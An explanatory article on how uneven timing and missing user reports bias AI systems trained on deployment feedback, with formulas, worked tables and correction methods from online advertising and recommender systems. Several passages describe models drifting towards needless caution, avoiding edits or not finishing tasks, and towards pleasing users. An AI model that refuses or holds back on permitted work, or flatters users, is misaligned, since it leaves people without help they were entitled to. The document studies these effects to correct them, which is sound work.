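# How Uneven Reporting of Good and Bad Outcomes Skews AI Systems Trained on Deployment Feedback

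## How the timing of reports changes what a system learns

Deployment feedback is information that a developer gathers about an AI system once people are using it, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, complaints, purchases, edits that a programmer keeps or deletes, and reports of harm. Developers have long used this feedback to find faults. Increasingly, they also train on it, so reports about one version of a system shape the next.

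People report good and bad outcomes at different speeds, and some outcomes they never report. A customer whose refund goes to the wrong account will probably complain that day, while a customer whose refund arrives has no reason to write again. In other settings, people express thanks at once and discover the damage weeks later. A system trained on the reports received so far therefore learns from an unrepresentative sample, and its behaviour can drift towards caution or towards pleasing the user without anyone intending it.

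### From a user's reaction to a new model

The code-editor company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, in a cycle of about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this cycle. Cursor serves the current version to its users, and software inside the editor records user signals, which are any user actions that a developer reads as feedback. A data pipeline turns these signals into rewards, the numbers that training is meant to increase. The engineers use the rewards to adjust the model's weights, test the updated model for anything that got worse, and deploy it.

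Each round of training on deployment feedback has a cut-off, when the developer stops collecting reports and starts training. Reports that arrive later miss that round. At Cursor, most interactions are short, and feedback comes within an hour of a suggested edit. The company expects longer waits as its models take on bigger jobs in the background and users check in every few hours or less often.

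The delay is the time from an outcome to its report. An outcome with no report by the cut-off is pending, and the developer can't tell whether its report will ever come. Delay by itself does limited harm. *Extending Open Bandit Pipeline to Simulate Industry Challenges* (van den Akker, Weber and colleagues, 2022), from the travel site Booking.com, treats a delay as unbiased if it is constant or random. If reports of good and bad outcomes are equally slow to arrive, the reports received so far are a small but fair sample.

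The problem is outcome-dependent delay, where the time a report takes to arrive depends on whether the outcome was good or bad. Bandit theory, the mathematics of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, calls this reward-dependent delay. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) allows the delay to be infinite, so it covers reports that never arrive as well as those that arrive late.

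Statisticians call data missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on unobserved data, "such as the observation value itself" (*Propensity score analysis with missing data using a multi-task neural network*). Survey data fit this definition if angry customers return the form and contented ones throw it away, but not if one form in ten is simply lost in the post.

### Three treatments of a pending outcome

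A developer who trains at the cut-off has three simple options for the pending outcomes: drop them, count them as failures, or count them as successes.

Dropping cases with no clear outcome report looks like the most careful option. According to *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression*, dropping incomplete cases is the default in most statistical software, and it gives unbiased estimates when the gaps do not depend on the outcome and the statistical model is right. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested this approach in a training loop where the researcher could check every true outcome. Each day, a small language model served simulated customers, and a second model judged from each customer's reaction whether the attempt had succeeded. Each night, the first model trained on the attempts judged successful. The last of the second model's three versions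 discarded silence, vague replies and polite thanks for the effort.

When cases were dropped in a simulated web shop, at most 10% of the examples the model learned from were failures in four of five runs. But those four runs learned from only 10–13% of their successful attempts, which left about two examples a day, compared with about 20 for a model trained on the true outcomes. They scored 53–60 out of 100 after two weeks and 9–22 by day 60. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open. Dropped cases also carry no penalty, which at Cursor taught Composer to produce more of them.

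Meta counted silence as failure when it built a reward model for its chat assistant. A reward model predicts the reward a response would receive. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) labelled a response 1 if the user had attached a heart-shaped "Love" reaction and 0 otherwise. Users attach one to about 0.1% of messages, so nearly every 0 comes from a user who did nothing. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of labelling because a user can read a useful answer without copying it. If a success is confirmed only after the response has been labelled a failure, the wrong label is called a fake negative, a problem that advertisers encountered first.

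Some customer-service software counts a customer's silence as success. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* distinguishes a "hard" resolution, which usually requires the customer's confirmation, from a "soft" one, where the customer leaves without asking for more help. According to a post on the company's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), Intercom reverses a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, but still counts a success if the customer gives up and sends an e-mail three days later. VentureBeat reports that Intercom has used reinforcement learning on resolution outcomes to train the model behind its agent, Fin. If those outcomes include soft resolutions, a customer who leaves in frustration affects the model's training much as a satisfied one would.

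### The odds formula

The effect of dropping pending outcomes has an exact form. Suppose a system handles N tasks and a share p of them turn out well. By the cut-off, users have reported a share g of the good outcomes and a share h of the bad ones. The developer then holds N × p × g good reports and N × (1 − p) × h bad ones. Dividing good reports by bad ones gives the observed odds of success:

observed odds = p / (1 − p) × g / h

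The true odds are p / (1 − p), so uneven reporting multiplies them by g/h, the reporting ratio. Because N cancels out, more feedback of the same kind does not shrink the error and only makes the developer more confident in a wrong figure. Low reporting rates alone do not bias the estimate. If users report 2% of both good and bad outcomes, the ratio is 1, and the missing reports only make the estimate noisier.

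Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal (2022), in *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness*, derive the same factor for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. They consider medical studies that deliberately include a larger share of sick people than of healthy people. This uneven sampling shifts the model's baseline by the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' sampling rates, but leaves the estimated effects of other variables intact. An analyst must know or estimate that ratio to undo the shift.

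Medical researchers can know this ratio because they designed the sample. Han and colleagues also knew theirs, because they raised the share of Love reactions in their training data from about 0.1% to 10%, which multiplies the odds by roughly 110. But nobody at Meta sets the share of contented users who react at all.

### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a system succeeds on 90% of its tasks. Users eventually report half of the good outcomes, after 30 days on average, and 90% of the bad ones, after one day on average. Both delays follow an exponential distribution, in which most reports come fairly early and a few come very late. Van den Akker and colleagues use the same distribution in their simulator because it is common in practice. After t days, users have reported a share g = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−t/30)) of the good outcomes and h = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−t)) of the bad ones.

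In this example, 1,000 tasks finish at the same moment, 900 with good outcomes and 100 with bad ones. The last three columns give the success rate the developer would compute under each treatment; the true rate is 90% in every row.

| Cut-off | Good reports | Bad reports | Pending dropped | Pending as failures | Pending as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 15 | 57 | 21% | 1.5% | 94% |
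| 30 days | 284 | 90 | 76% | 28% | 91% |
| Unlimited | 450 | 90 | 83% | 45% | 91% |

If outcomes that haven't been reported yet are dropped, a system that works nine times in ten appears after one day to fail four times in five. Waiting a month corrects most of that error. But the measured success rate never gets past 83%, because half of the good outcomes are never reported, compared with only a tenth of the bad ones.

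Counting silence as success gives the most accurate estimate here, but only because failures are rare and users report nearly all of them. If a system failed half the time and its users reported one failure in ten, the same method would give a success rate of 95%.

Waiting also means training on older data. At Cursor's pace, the model goes through 144 versions in 30 days, so a report that arrives after a month describes a model that users no longer have. Jackson and colleagues want the data to come from the model being trained, because older data makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

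### When the good news comes first

If the delays are swapped, so that good outcomes take a day on average to come back and bad ones take 30, and everything else stays the same, the observed success rate at a one-day cut-off is 99% with pending outcomes dropped. The rate falls at later cut-offs, passing the true 90% at about 24 days and settling at the same 83% as before. The developer may therefore overestimate or underestimate the success rate, depending on when they stop collecting outcomes.

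Published evidence on real products is mixed. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), a paper on estimating the quality of language-model systems, takes as fact that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave feedback, so that h exceeds g. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, found the opposite at a consumer-goods company, where customers had rated only 537 of 8,880 support conversations. When the researchers had GPT-4.1, a language model, score every transcript, satisfaction was 2.91 on a five-point scale across all conversations, compared with 3.62 for the rated ones. The model's scores correlated only moderately with customers' own ratings (about 0.65), and the study comes from the company whose platform did the scoring, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

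Positive feedback can also come first because users cannot yet see a mistake. Kongsilp ran a second test in which simulated customers asked an agent to change bookings and orders but could not see the database where those changes were supposed to be made. They sincerely thanked the agent after it had used the wrong payment method or broken a rule. The reader interpreted the thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it passed on as successes were failures. Real customers might discover such a mistake when the bill came, after the model had already trained on their thanks.

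### When the ranking of actions changes

A training process that only compares actions with one another can still rank them correctly when its success rates are wrong. If every action has the same reporting ratio, dropping pending outcomes multiplies every action's odds of success by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only when the ratio differs between actions.

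Suppose one method of handling a request succeeds 90% of the time (odds of 9) and another succeeds 80% of the time (odds of 4). If the better method has a reporting ratio of 0.35, about what the worked example had at 30 days, and the worse one has a ratio of 1, the observed odds are 3.2 and 4. The developer sees success rates of 76% and 80% and prefers the worse method. The ranking reverses when the better method's reporting ratio falls below four-ninths of the other's. Epidemiologists use the same quantity to correct comparisons between groups of patients. The method in *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* divides the observed odds ratio by what amounts to one group's reporting ratio over the other's.

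Wang and colleagues give the example of chat assistant users who copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a reply from an open-ended conversation, however much they liked it. A system that counts uncopied replies as failures would favour the factual answer even if users liked both equally often. Lancewicki and colleagues note that the bias can run in opposite directions for different actions, and prove limits on how well any algorithm can perform under such delays.

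Equal ratios don't protect a system that can choose to do nothing for a fixed reward. The level of the observed success rates then matters as well as their order, which partly explains how a coding model can come to avoid edits.

### From a wrong number to a lasting habit

The "values" a system learns are lasting tendencies that training on feedback reinforces, such as to act or hold back, or to agree or object. This definition leaves open whether the system has beliefs about what is good.

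Reinforcement learning typically makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and outputs with below-average rewards less likely. A low reward has the same effect whether it reflects real harm or thanks that have not arrived yet. Suppose that ambitious answers draw quick complaints and slow thanks, while cautious answers draw little of either. Each round of training can then make cautious answers more likely, and the next batch of feedback comes from the more cautious model.

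Kongsilp's web shop shows a habit forming in this way, though from misread reports rather than late ones. Before any training, the model completed a purchase on 19% of its test tasks. When trained on true outcomes, it did so on 99% by day 14. In the 12 runs that collapsed, the figure was 4%. Three of those runs collapsed on the first night, after an earlier version of the reader mistook between one and three polite farewells for success. In each case the customer thanked the model for trying and left without buying anything, and the model then trained on that attempt. It had never practised the test tasks, so it had picked up a general habit of not finishing. The model was very small and had very few lessons. A large model that trains on millions of reports would presumably not collapse in one night, but a steady bias in the reports would push it the same way for as long as the loop ran.

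### Uneven timing and deliberate caution

A developer may have good reason to want a cautious system, because some harms are far worse than the matching benefits are good. A reward can account for this explicitly. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in every training run, and varied only the weight on Love reactions, from 0 to 0.1 to 0.3. Because these weights are stated, a colleague who thinks safety deserves more than 0.3 can dispute the choice directly.

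Uneven reporting has the same arithmetical effect as an unstated weight on failures. If the developer drops pending outcomes, each failure counts h/g times as much, relative to a success, as it would with complete reports. In the worked example, that is about 35 times as much at the one-day cut-off, a little under 3 times at 30 days and 1.8 times after unlimited waiting. Collecting data for another month therefore cuts the weight on harm by a factor of about 12, which is hard to justify on any moral view. If the delays for successes and failures are swapped, the weight at one day is less than a tenth, and a developer who meant to weigh harm heavily could end up with a system that gives it very little weight.

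Developers can check for an effect of delay by recomputing the rewards with a later cut-off, which will change that effect but not a weight they chose themselves. The check misses outcomes that users never report, because their effect doesn't change with the cut-off either. To find those, developers need some outcomes that someone has verified without waiting for users to report them.

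## Advertising: purchases that are confirmed days after the click

Researchers in online advertising have worked on delayed feedback since at least 2014. Within a few weeks they learn which clicks led to a purchase, so they can check their corrections against actual outcomes, which most developers of AI assistants cannot do.

Many advertisers pay only when someone who clicks on an ad goes on to buy something. The company that places the ads must therefore predict, while a web page is still loading, how likely a click is to end in a purchase. It uses this probability to estimate what showing the ad is worth, and bids that much for the space. If the prediction is too low, the company bids too little and loses space that would have been worth buying.

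A shop's software reports a purchase when it happens, which may be weeks after the click, but reports nothing when a customer decides not to buy. The company therefore cannot tell a refusal from a purchase that is still to come, a problem that *Contextual Bandits under Delayed Feedback* (Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues, 2018) describes.

This makes h, the reported share of bad outcomes, zero in the odds formula. A company that dropped its pending clicks would keep only the buyers and compute a success rate of 100%. Companies therefore count clicks with no reported purchase as failures, which produces fake negatives, and then try to correct for them.

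### Fresh data or certain labels

Much of the research uses one public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, which covers 60 days of clicks and tracks each click for 30 days. In these data, 61% of purchases come within a day of the click, 81% within a week, and the rest within 30 days, according to Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction*. On Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, 78% come within a day. Some sellers have much shorter delays. For the two whose private data appear in *MTL-MHOL* (2026), the longest were about 22 and 18 hours.

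A company can label clicks more accurately by waiting longer for purchases to be confirmed, but its model then falls out of date. In *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020), Yasui, Morishita and colleagues calculate that, with the Criteo data, a company would have to wait at least two weeks to label about 90% of cases correctly. By then the ads have changed. Yasui and colleagues cite a figure of 11.3% for the share of traffic from new campaigns. Prices, seasons and special events also change the purchase rate. According to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022), waiting the full 30 days would leave the model severely out of date.

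Training at once causes a different problem, because delays vary between products. *Real Negatives Matter* (Gu, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) points out that expensive products take longer to sell than cheap ones. Suppose that 10% of clicks on a sofa lead to a purchase, after an average of 14 days, and 8% of clicks on a phone charger do, after an average of one day. If both delays are exponential, then a week after the clicks the company has seen purchases from 3.9% of the sofa clicks and 8.0% of the charger clicks. It would bid too little for sofa clicks relative to charger clicks. If the two products earned the same per sale, it would favor the charger even though sofa clicks lead to more purchases.

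### Modelling the delay

Olivier Chapelle, in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), proposed predicting the delay along with the purchase. One model estimates p, the probability that a click ever leads to a purchase. Another estimates λ, the daily rate at which eventual buyers buy, which makes their average delay 1/λ days. Both estimates depend on what the company knows about the user and the ad. The company discards the delay model after training.

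If a purchase arrives d days after the click, its likelihood under the two models is p × λ × exp(−λd). A click that has produced nothing after e days has two possible explanations. The user may never buy, which has probability 1 − p, or may be going to buy later than day e, which has probability p × exp(−λe). The likelihood of the silence is the sum:

1 − p + p × exp(−λe)

Training adjusts both models together to make the recorded data, both purchases and clicks with no purchase yet, as likely as possible. The chance that a click with no purchase yet will still lead to one is the formula's second term divided by the whole sum. The table shows this chance for p = 0.1 and an average delay of seven days.

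| Days since the click | Clicks with a purchase so far | Chance that a silent click still leads to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| 14 | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 9.9% | 0.15% |

A day without a purchase is almost no evidence that the click has failed, since the chance of a purchase has fallen only from 10% to 8.8%. After 30 days, the evidence is nearly conclusive. Chapelle describes the idea as discarding a click with no purchase when it is too early to tell and treating it as a failure once the expected delay has passed. The likelihood makes that change gradually. In this example, a click with no purchase after one day lowers the estimate of p about an eighth as strongly as a certain refusal would, and after 30 days it does so 98% as strongly.

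The weak point of Chapelle's model is its assumption that delays are exponential. The model uses early purchases to estimate how many late ones will follow, and the estimate will be wrong if real delays follow a different curve. Yasui and colleagues found that purchases in the Criteo data rise and fall on a 24-hour cycle, because people browse more at certain hours, and that the pattern differs between campaigns. In their test, Chapelle's model still did better than ignoring the delay, lowering the log loss, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, from 0.4076 to 0.3989.

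Chapelle's model was also slow to train, taking Yasui and colleagues about 140 hours on seven three-week samples. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, attributed this to the likelihood, which has no closed-form solution and may have several peaks. They proposed fitting the simple model that ignores delays, then correcting its answer with a separate estimate of the delay. Chen and colleagues had trouble getting Chapelle's model to settle on a solution with Taobao's much larger data, and left it out of their comparison.

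### Adding a second record when the purchase arrives

*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues at Twitter, 2019) presents a way to train immediately without modelling the delay. The team was predicting clicks on video ads rather than purchases, but a click can also come a minute, an hour or even a day after the ad appears. Training immediately mattered because, in their internal tests, delaying the model's updates by even five minutes could be very damaging.

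The system enters every ad into the training data as a failure as soon as a user sees it. If the user later clicks, the system adds a second copy of the record, labelled a success, and leaves the original, now a fake negative, in place. Because the data is wrong in a known way, the error can be corrected.

Suppose the system shows N ads and a share p of them eventually succeed. The stream then holds N failures, because every ad enters as one, and N × p successes. A model trained on it will learn the observed rate b:

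b = Np / (N + Np) = p / (1 + p)

Solving for p gives p = b / (1 − b). With a true rate of 10%, 1,000 ads produce 1,000 failures and 100 successes, so b is 9.1%, which the formula converts back to 10%. Ktena and colleagues call this correction fake negative calibration.

They also tried correcting the records during training. Each success gets a weight of 1 + p and each failure a weight of (1 − p)(1 + p), using the model's current estimate of p because the true value is unknown. In the example, the 100 successes then count as 110 and the 1,000 failures as 990, which restores the 10% rate. They adapted a third approach from research on learning without confirmed failures. It reverses the earlier failure update whenever a success arrives.

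The calculation relies on a steady flow of ads. In a long-running campaign, successes from older ads make up for those that today's ads have not produced yet, but a new campaign has no older ads. If its 1,000 clicks are all one day old, and the purchase rate and delay match Chapelle's example, the stream contains 1,000 failures and 13 successes, and the inversion returns a purchase rate of 1.3% instead of 10%. Ktena and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that the model always trains on the fake negative before the success that corrects it.

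In a test on past data, they trained on 668 million records from four days and scored the predictions for the next day, after waiting nine hours for late clicks. The score was the percentage improvement over always predicting the average click rate. A deep neural network scored 7.8 without correction, 12.1 with Chapelle's method, and 13.5 to 13.6 with each of the three new methods.

They then ran the new methods on live traffic for a week, giving each model 1% of traffic. Compared with the uncorrected model, weighting raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 55% and calibration by 54%. The click rate also rose by 23%, so the revenue gain probably came partly from better-matched ads and not just from showing more of them. The experiment ignored advertisers' budgets when choosing ads, so the gain might be smaller in normal operation. The model that reversed earlier updates had done well on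 past data but became unstable within two days on live traffic.

### Giving early purchases more weight

Yasui and colleagues, at the Japanese advertising company CyberAgent, treated the problem as a mismatch between the labels the company has at the cut-off and those it would have after waiting. They called this mismatch feedback shift and corrected for it with importance weighting, which counts some training examples more than others so that the sample resembles the population it should represent.

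A purchase that has already arrived gets a weight of one divided by the probability that it would have arrived by now. A click with no purchase yet gets a weight equal to the probability that none will come. In Chapelle's example, of 1,000 day-old clicks, about 13 have led to purchases and 987 have not. Each purchase gets a weight of 7.5, for a total of about 100, and each click without a purchase gets 0.912, for a total of 900. The weighted success rate is again 10%.

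The company can estimate these probabilities from its own past data. Yasui and colleagues set an imaginary cut-off a week before the real one, then found which clicks looked like refusals at the first cut-off but had led to a purchase by the second. They trained a model to recognise those clicks and used it to set the weights. This avoids assuming any particular delay curve, though it assumes that last week's delays resemble this week's and that few purchases take longer than the extra week.

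On the Criteo data, the weighting lowered the log loss to 0.3928, from 0.3989 for Chapelle's model, and cut training time from 140 hours to 2.1. The weighted model ranked clicks no better than Chapelle's, so the lower loss came from more accurate probabilities. In CyberAgent's own data, the improvement was statistically significant for only one of three campaigns, which tracked purchases for a week. The other two tracked them for three days and one day, which left less delay to correct.

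Yasui and colleagues ran that one campaign for 14 days, choosing at random between the corrected and uncorrected models at each auction. Over about a million ad views, the corrected model brought in 31% more purchases and spent 28% more. The cost per purchase fell by 2%, a difference that could be chance. The uncorrected model had evidently been bidding too low because it counted late purchases as refusals. This drift towards caution meant that the company was missing purchases that cost no more than the ones it was getting.

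### Confirmed failures and corrected labels

In the example above, 87 of the 1,000 clicks will lead to purchases that have not arrived yet. Importance weighting compensates by making the 13 early buyers count for more. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) argues that this fails when no early buyer resembles the late ones, as may happen with a new product.

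They corrected the labels instead. Another model estimates the probability w that a silent click will still lead to a purchase, and training counts the click as w of a success and 1 − w of a failure. With w at 8.8%, the 987 silent clicks add 87 successes to the 13 already confirmed. Wang, Sun and colleagues prove that this gives the same expected training loss as the true labels would, if w is correct. They learn w in the same way, by pretending that the data was cut off earlier.

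If that cut-off is too recent, many late purchases still look like refusals in the data meant to teach the model about them, but if it is too early, the model learns from old clicks. A cut-off of about a week worked best on the Criteo data. Even then, the model was worse at recognising fake negatives whose purchases came later. It ranked a fake negative above a real refusal 87% of the time in the fifth of cases with the shortest delays, and 78% in the fifth with the longest.

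*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a method meant to balance accurate labels against fresh data for companies that update their models continuously. The method waits briefly before labelling a click and adds a second record only if a purchase comes after that. Gu and colleagues, at Alibaba, noticed that duplicating records for buyers but not for other users makes buyers' characteristics too common in the training data. Their method, DEFER, therefore also adds a second record when the time for a purchase runs out without one.

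Every click then appears twice. Suppose that 4% of users buy during the short wait and 6% buy later. From 1,000 clicks, the 40 early buyers produce 80 success records, the 60 late buyers produce 60 success records and 60 fake negatives, and the 900 others produce 1,800 failure records. The observed rate is 140 out of 2,000, or 7%, which is below the true 10% by half the share of late buyers. A separate model estimates the probability of a late purchase for each click, and the training weights correct the shortfall.

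Chen and colleagues, also at Alibaba, objected that a fake negative with a reduced weight still trains the model to predict that the user didn't buy. Wang, Sun and colleagues raised much the same objection a year later. Chen and colleagues' method, DEFUSE, estimates the chance that each recorded negative is fake and trains the model on it partly as a purchase.

### How much the corrections recover

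Gu and colleagues compared these approaches by replaying the Criteo data, training on each hour and testing on the next. In the table, 0% is the performance of a model that stopped updating, and 100% is that of a model that received the true labels immediately. Ranking measures how often a model scores a random buyer above a random non-buyer.

| Training method | Ranking gap closed | Log-loss gap closed |
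|---|---|---|
| Wait 15 minutes, ignore later purchases | −24% | −47% |
| Ktena and colleagues, no correction | 77% | 73% |
| Ktena and colleagues, calibration | 77% | 50% |
| Ktena and colleagues, weighting | 77% | 93% |
| Yang and colleagues | 84% | 96% |
| Gu and colleagues | 90% | 97% |

In the first row, training on fresh data with uncorrected fake negatives made the model worse than if the company had stopped training it. Adding the late purchases when they arrived recovered most of the loss, even without adjusting the weights.

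Calibration did well at Twitter but surprisingly badly on the Criteo data. It can't change the ranking, because it raises every prediction by the same formula, and it made the probabilities less accurate, possibly because the inversion magnifies errors more when success is common. About 23% of Criteo clicks lead to a purchase. On Alibaba's data, where the rate was about 10%, calibration improved the log loss.

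These percentages depend heavily on the starting point. Chen and colleagues also tested DEFER on the Criteo data and found that it closed only 39% of the ranking gap, although its raw score was nearly the same as in the original paper (0.838 and 0.839). Their starting model was better, so the same score represented less progress. Their own method, DEFUSE, closed 52% of the gap. When they counted only purchases within one day of the click, DEFER closed 94% and DEFUSE 95%. The problem appears nearly solved for delays of a day, but delays of a month still hurt ranking considerably. Even a version of DEFUSE that was given exact information about which failures were fake closed only 62% of the 30-day gap.

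Wang, Sun and colleagues worked with models that a company retrains from scratch every day or week. Averaged over four types of neural network, their label correction closed 78% of the gap in ranking quality between training on the observed labels and training on the true ones. Yasui and colleagues' weighting closed between 45% and 55%, and Chapelle's model between 20% and 24%.

It is less clear that any of these methods beats simply waiting. Li, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Follow the Prophet*, replayed three sets of advertising data and found that waiting for a well-chosen period did better than the corrections of Ktena and colleagues and of Yasui and colleagues, though the Yasui corrections were not designed for continuous updating. Gu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested only plain waiting methods that waited an hour at most, so some of the improvement they report may come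 from a weak baseline.

Li and colleagues did beat the best waiting period, by predicting purchases over several time windows at once. One part of their model predicts whether a purchase will come within a day, another within a week, and so on up to 30 days. Each part trains only on clicks at least as old as its window, so its labels are final. Another model learns how much weight to give each prediction, based on which came closest to the prediction of a model trained on complete labels. On the Criteo data, the one-day prediction was closest in only 9% of cases, although 60% of purchases arrive within a day. The 30-day prediction was closest in 25%.

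The live tests at Alibaba showed encouraging gains, but the causes are hard to separate. DEFER raised the add-to-cart rate by 8.5% over a model that did not update, so the figure combines the benefits of fresh data and the correction. Gu and colleagues also report a 6% rise in purchases per click from a different method. That method resembles Li and colleagues' set of predictions and suits models that a company retrains less often. A version of DEFUSE raised purchases per click by 2.3% in a setting that counted purchases within a day.

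Recent work addresses harder targets. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) concerns the value of the sales that follow a click, and *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) concerns net purchases, which exclude refunded ones. Refunds violate one of the assumptions that Safari and colleagues list for Chapelle's model, that a purchase can never be undone. They also reverse the usual order of feedback, because the good outcome is recorded before the bad one.

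### When the true label never arrives

All these corrections also depend on the assumption in that list that almost no purchases happen after the tracking period ends. Chapelle's method needs it to separate slow buyers from people who will never buy. The methods of Yasui and colleagues and of Wang, Sun and colleagues need it because they learn from old clicks, whose labels must be reliable. In advertising the assumption is reasonable, partly because companies make it true by contract. If the advertiser pays only for purchases within 30 days, a purchase on day 31 does not count as a success. The shop's software also records each sale without the customer having to report it.

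An AI assistant's successes often leave no such record. Suppose that only a share r of good outcomes is ever reported. Chapelle's likelihood for silence then becomes:

1 − pr + pr × exp(−λe)

The likelihood of a reported success changes in the same way, to pr × λ × exp(−λd). Since p and r appear only as a product, an assistant that succeeds 45% of the time and has every success reported produces the same data as one that succeeds 90% of the time and has half its successes reported. Neither more reports nor a better delay curve can distinguish the two, and Chapelle's method would return 45% for both.

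The other methods have the same limit. For the assistant with a 90% success rate, Ktena and colleagues' stream would hold 1,000 failures and 450 successes per 1,000 tasks, and the inversion would give a success rate of 45%. An imaginary earlier cut-off doesn't help, because the older data already records the unreported successes as failures. DEFER might make the data worse. When the waiting period ended, it would add 550 tasks to the training data as confirmed failures, including 450 successes that nobody had reported.

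If users confirm some kinds of good answer more often than others, the corrections would remove the bias that comes from slow reports but not the bias that comes from missing ones. The assistant would still learn to favour the kinds of answer people tend to confirm.

Advertising methods therefore suit assistant tasks whose outcomes are recorded without the user's help. If a support agent issues a refund, the bank's confirmation will arrive within a few days, and its absence after a month means something went wrong. A developer could treat that delay much as Criteo treats the delay between a click and a purchase. When a user asks about a medical symptom or a difficult conversation with a relative, no such record is created, so a month of silence is little evidence of whether the advice was good.

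## Recommendation: early signals that stand in for long-term satisfaction

Recommender systems choose the videos, songs or articles that a platform shows each user. They often aim for an outcome that builds up over weeks, such as a listening habit or a decision to keep a subscription, rather than a single event like the purchase an advertiser waits for. Some evidence about the gradual outcome arrives every day, so a developer can forecast it before it is complete.

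### Why quick reactions dominate

A click or a play reaches the platform within seconds. Disappointment may leave no record, because a listener who dislikes a podcast doesn't come back, and it takes weeks to tell that apart from a break between episodes. A recommender trained on plays therefore receives positive feedback before negative feedback, and learns to favour shows that people will try over shows they will keep listening to.

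Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, explain why most platforms train on quick reactions anyway. A single recommendation has such a tiny effect on two months of listening that they compare measuring it to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. If a listener does form a habit, it is unclear how much credit belongs to the first recommendation and how much to later reminders. Separate teams also run the home page, search and playlists, and each tries to improve the immediate results of its own part.

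At the audio service Spotify, they made the problem manageable by following one show at a time. They count the days, out of the 59 after a first listen, on which the user returns to that show, and call the expected number its stickiness. The system then scores each show a user hasn't tried:

score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected return days)

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying one show and, after trying it, would return on two days. The same user has a 6% chance of trying another show and would return to it on six days. The scores are 0.30 and 0.42. A system trained on plays would recommend the first show, and Spotify's would recommend the second.

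In a one-week test, Maystre and colleagues compared this score with the older method of picking the show the user was most likely to play. All the methods tested chose the same show for 37% of users. For the other users, the new score raised listening to the recommended show over 60 days by 81% and the number of active days by 32%, but fewer people tried the show. A nine-week test changed one row of recommendations on the home screen. By week eight, users were listening to 1.7% more podcast minutes across the whole app, and 5.4% more of them had found a show they stuck with. Much of the gain took weeks to appear, so a short test would have understated it.

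But a system that learns stickiness from complete 60-day records can't estimate it for a show released last week. Spotify gave all such shows the same default score, whether or not listeners would keep returning to them.

### Forecasting a habit before it has formed

*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) uses each day's data as it arrives, recording whether a listener returns to a show on each day after the first listen. It treats a new show as a random draw from the same population as older shows, whose complete records reveal the usual pattern of returns and how strongly early days predict later ones. A Bayesian model starts from that pattern and updates its forecast daily. It treats future days as unknown, which avoids the fake negatives that advertisers face.

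A simplified version, with invented numbers, uses only the first week. Suppose that past shows averaged 3.4 return days in total, 1.0 of them in the first week, and that a new show's listeners have averaged 1.5 days in their first week. The forecast is:

forecast = 3.4 + c / (s + v/M) × (1.5 − 1.0)

Here c is the covariance between first-week and total returns across past shows (0.36), s is the variance of first-week returns between shows (0.09), v is the variance between listeners of the same show (1.8), and M is the number of listeners observed. When M is small, v/M is large, so the forecast stays close to the average of past shows.

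| Listeners observed for a week | Forecast return days | Standard deviation | Chance that a random draw exceeds 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 20 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 2,000 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 66% |

Even with unlimited listeners, the standard deviation would not fall below 0.9, because the first week doesn't fully determine the other seven. Only waiting removes that uncertainty, but the wait is fairly short in Spotify's data. McDonald and colleagues calculate that, with enough listeners, eight days of data explain half of the variance in stickiness between shows and a month explains 95%.

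The last column of the table shows how the forecast guides exploration (trying options whose value is still uncertain). Thompson sampling draws one random value from each show's forecast distribution and recommends the show with the highest draw. If the only alternative were an established show known to average 5.0 return days, the new show would get 14% of recommendations at the start and 66% after 2,000 listeners. A system that always chose the highest average forecast would never have tried the new show.

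### Comparison with waiting and with a quick proxy

McDonald and colleagues simulated 180 days of recommendations using real listening records for 200 shows. They compared the forecasting method with one that learned only from complete 60-day outcomes and another that learned only from whether listeners returned the day after discovering a show. They scored each method by regret, the number of return days lost by not always recommending the best show. The next-day method kept pace with the forecasting method for about a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on shows that often brought people back once. The 60-day method had no outcomes to learn from for the first 60 days. The forecasting method's regret was closer to that of a hypothetical system given all 60 days of outcomes immediately than to that of either competitor.

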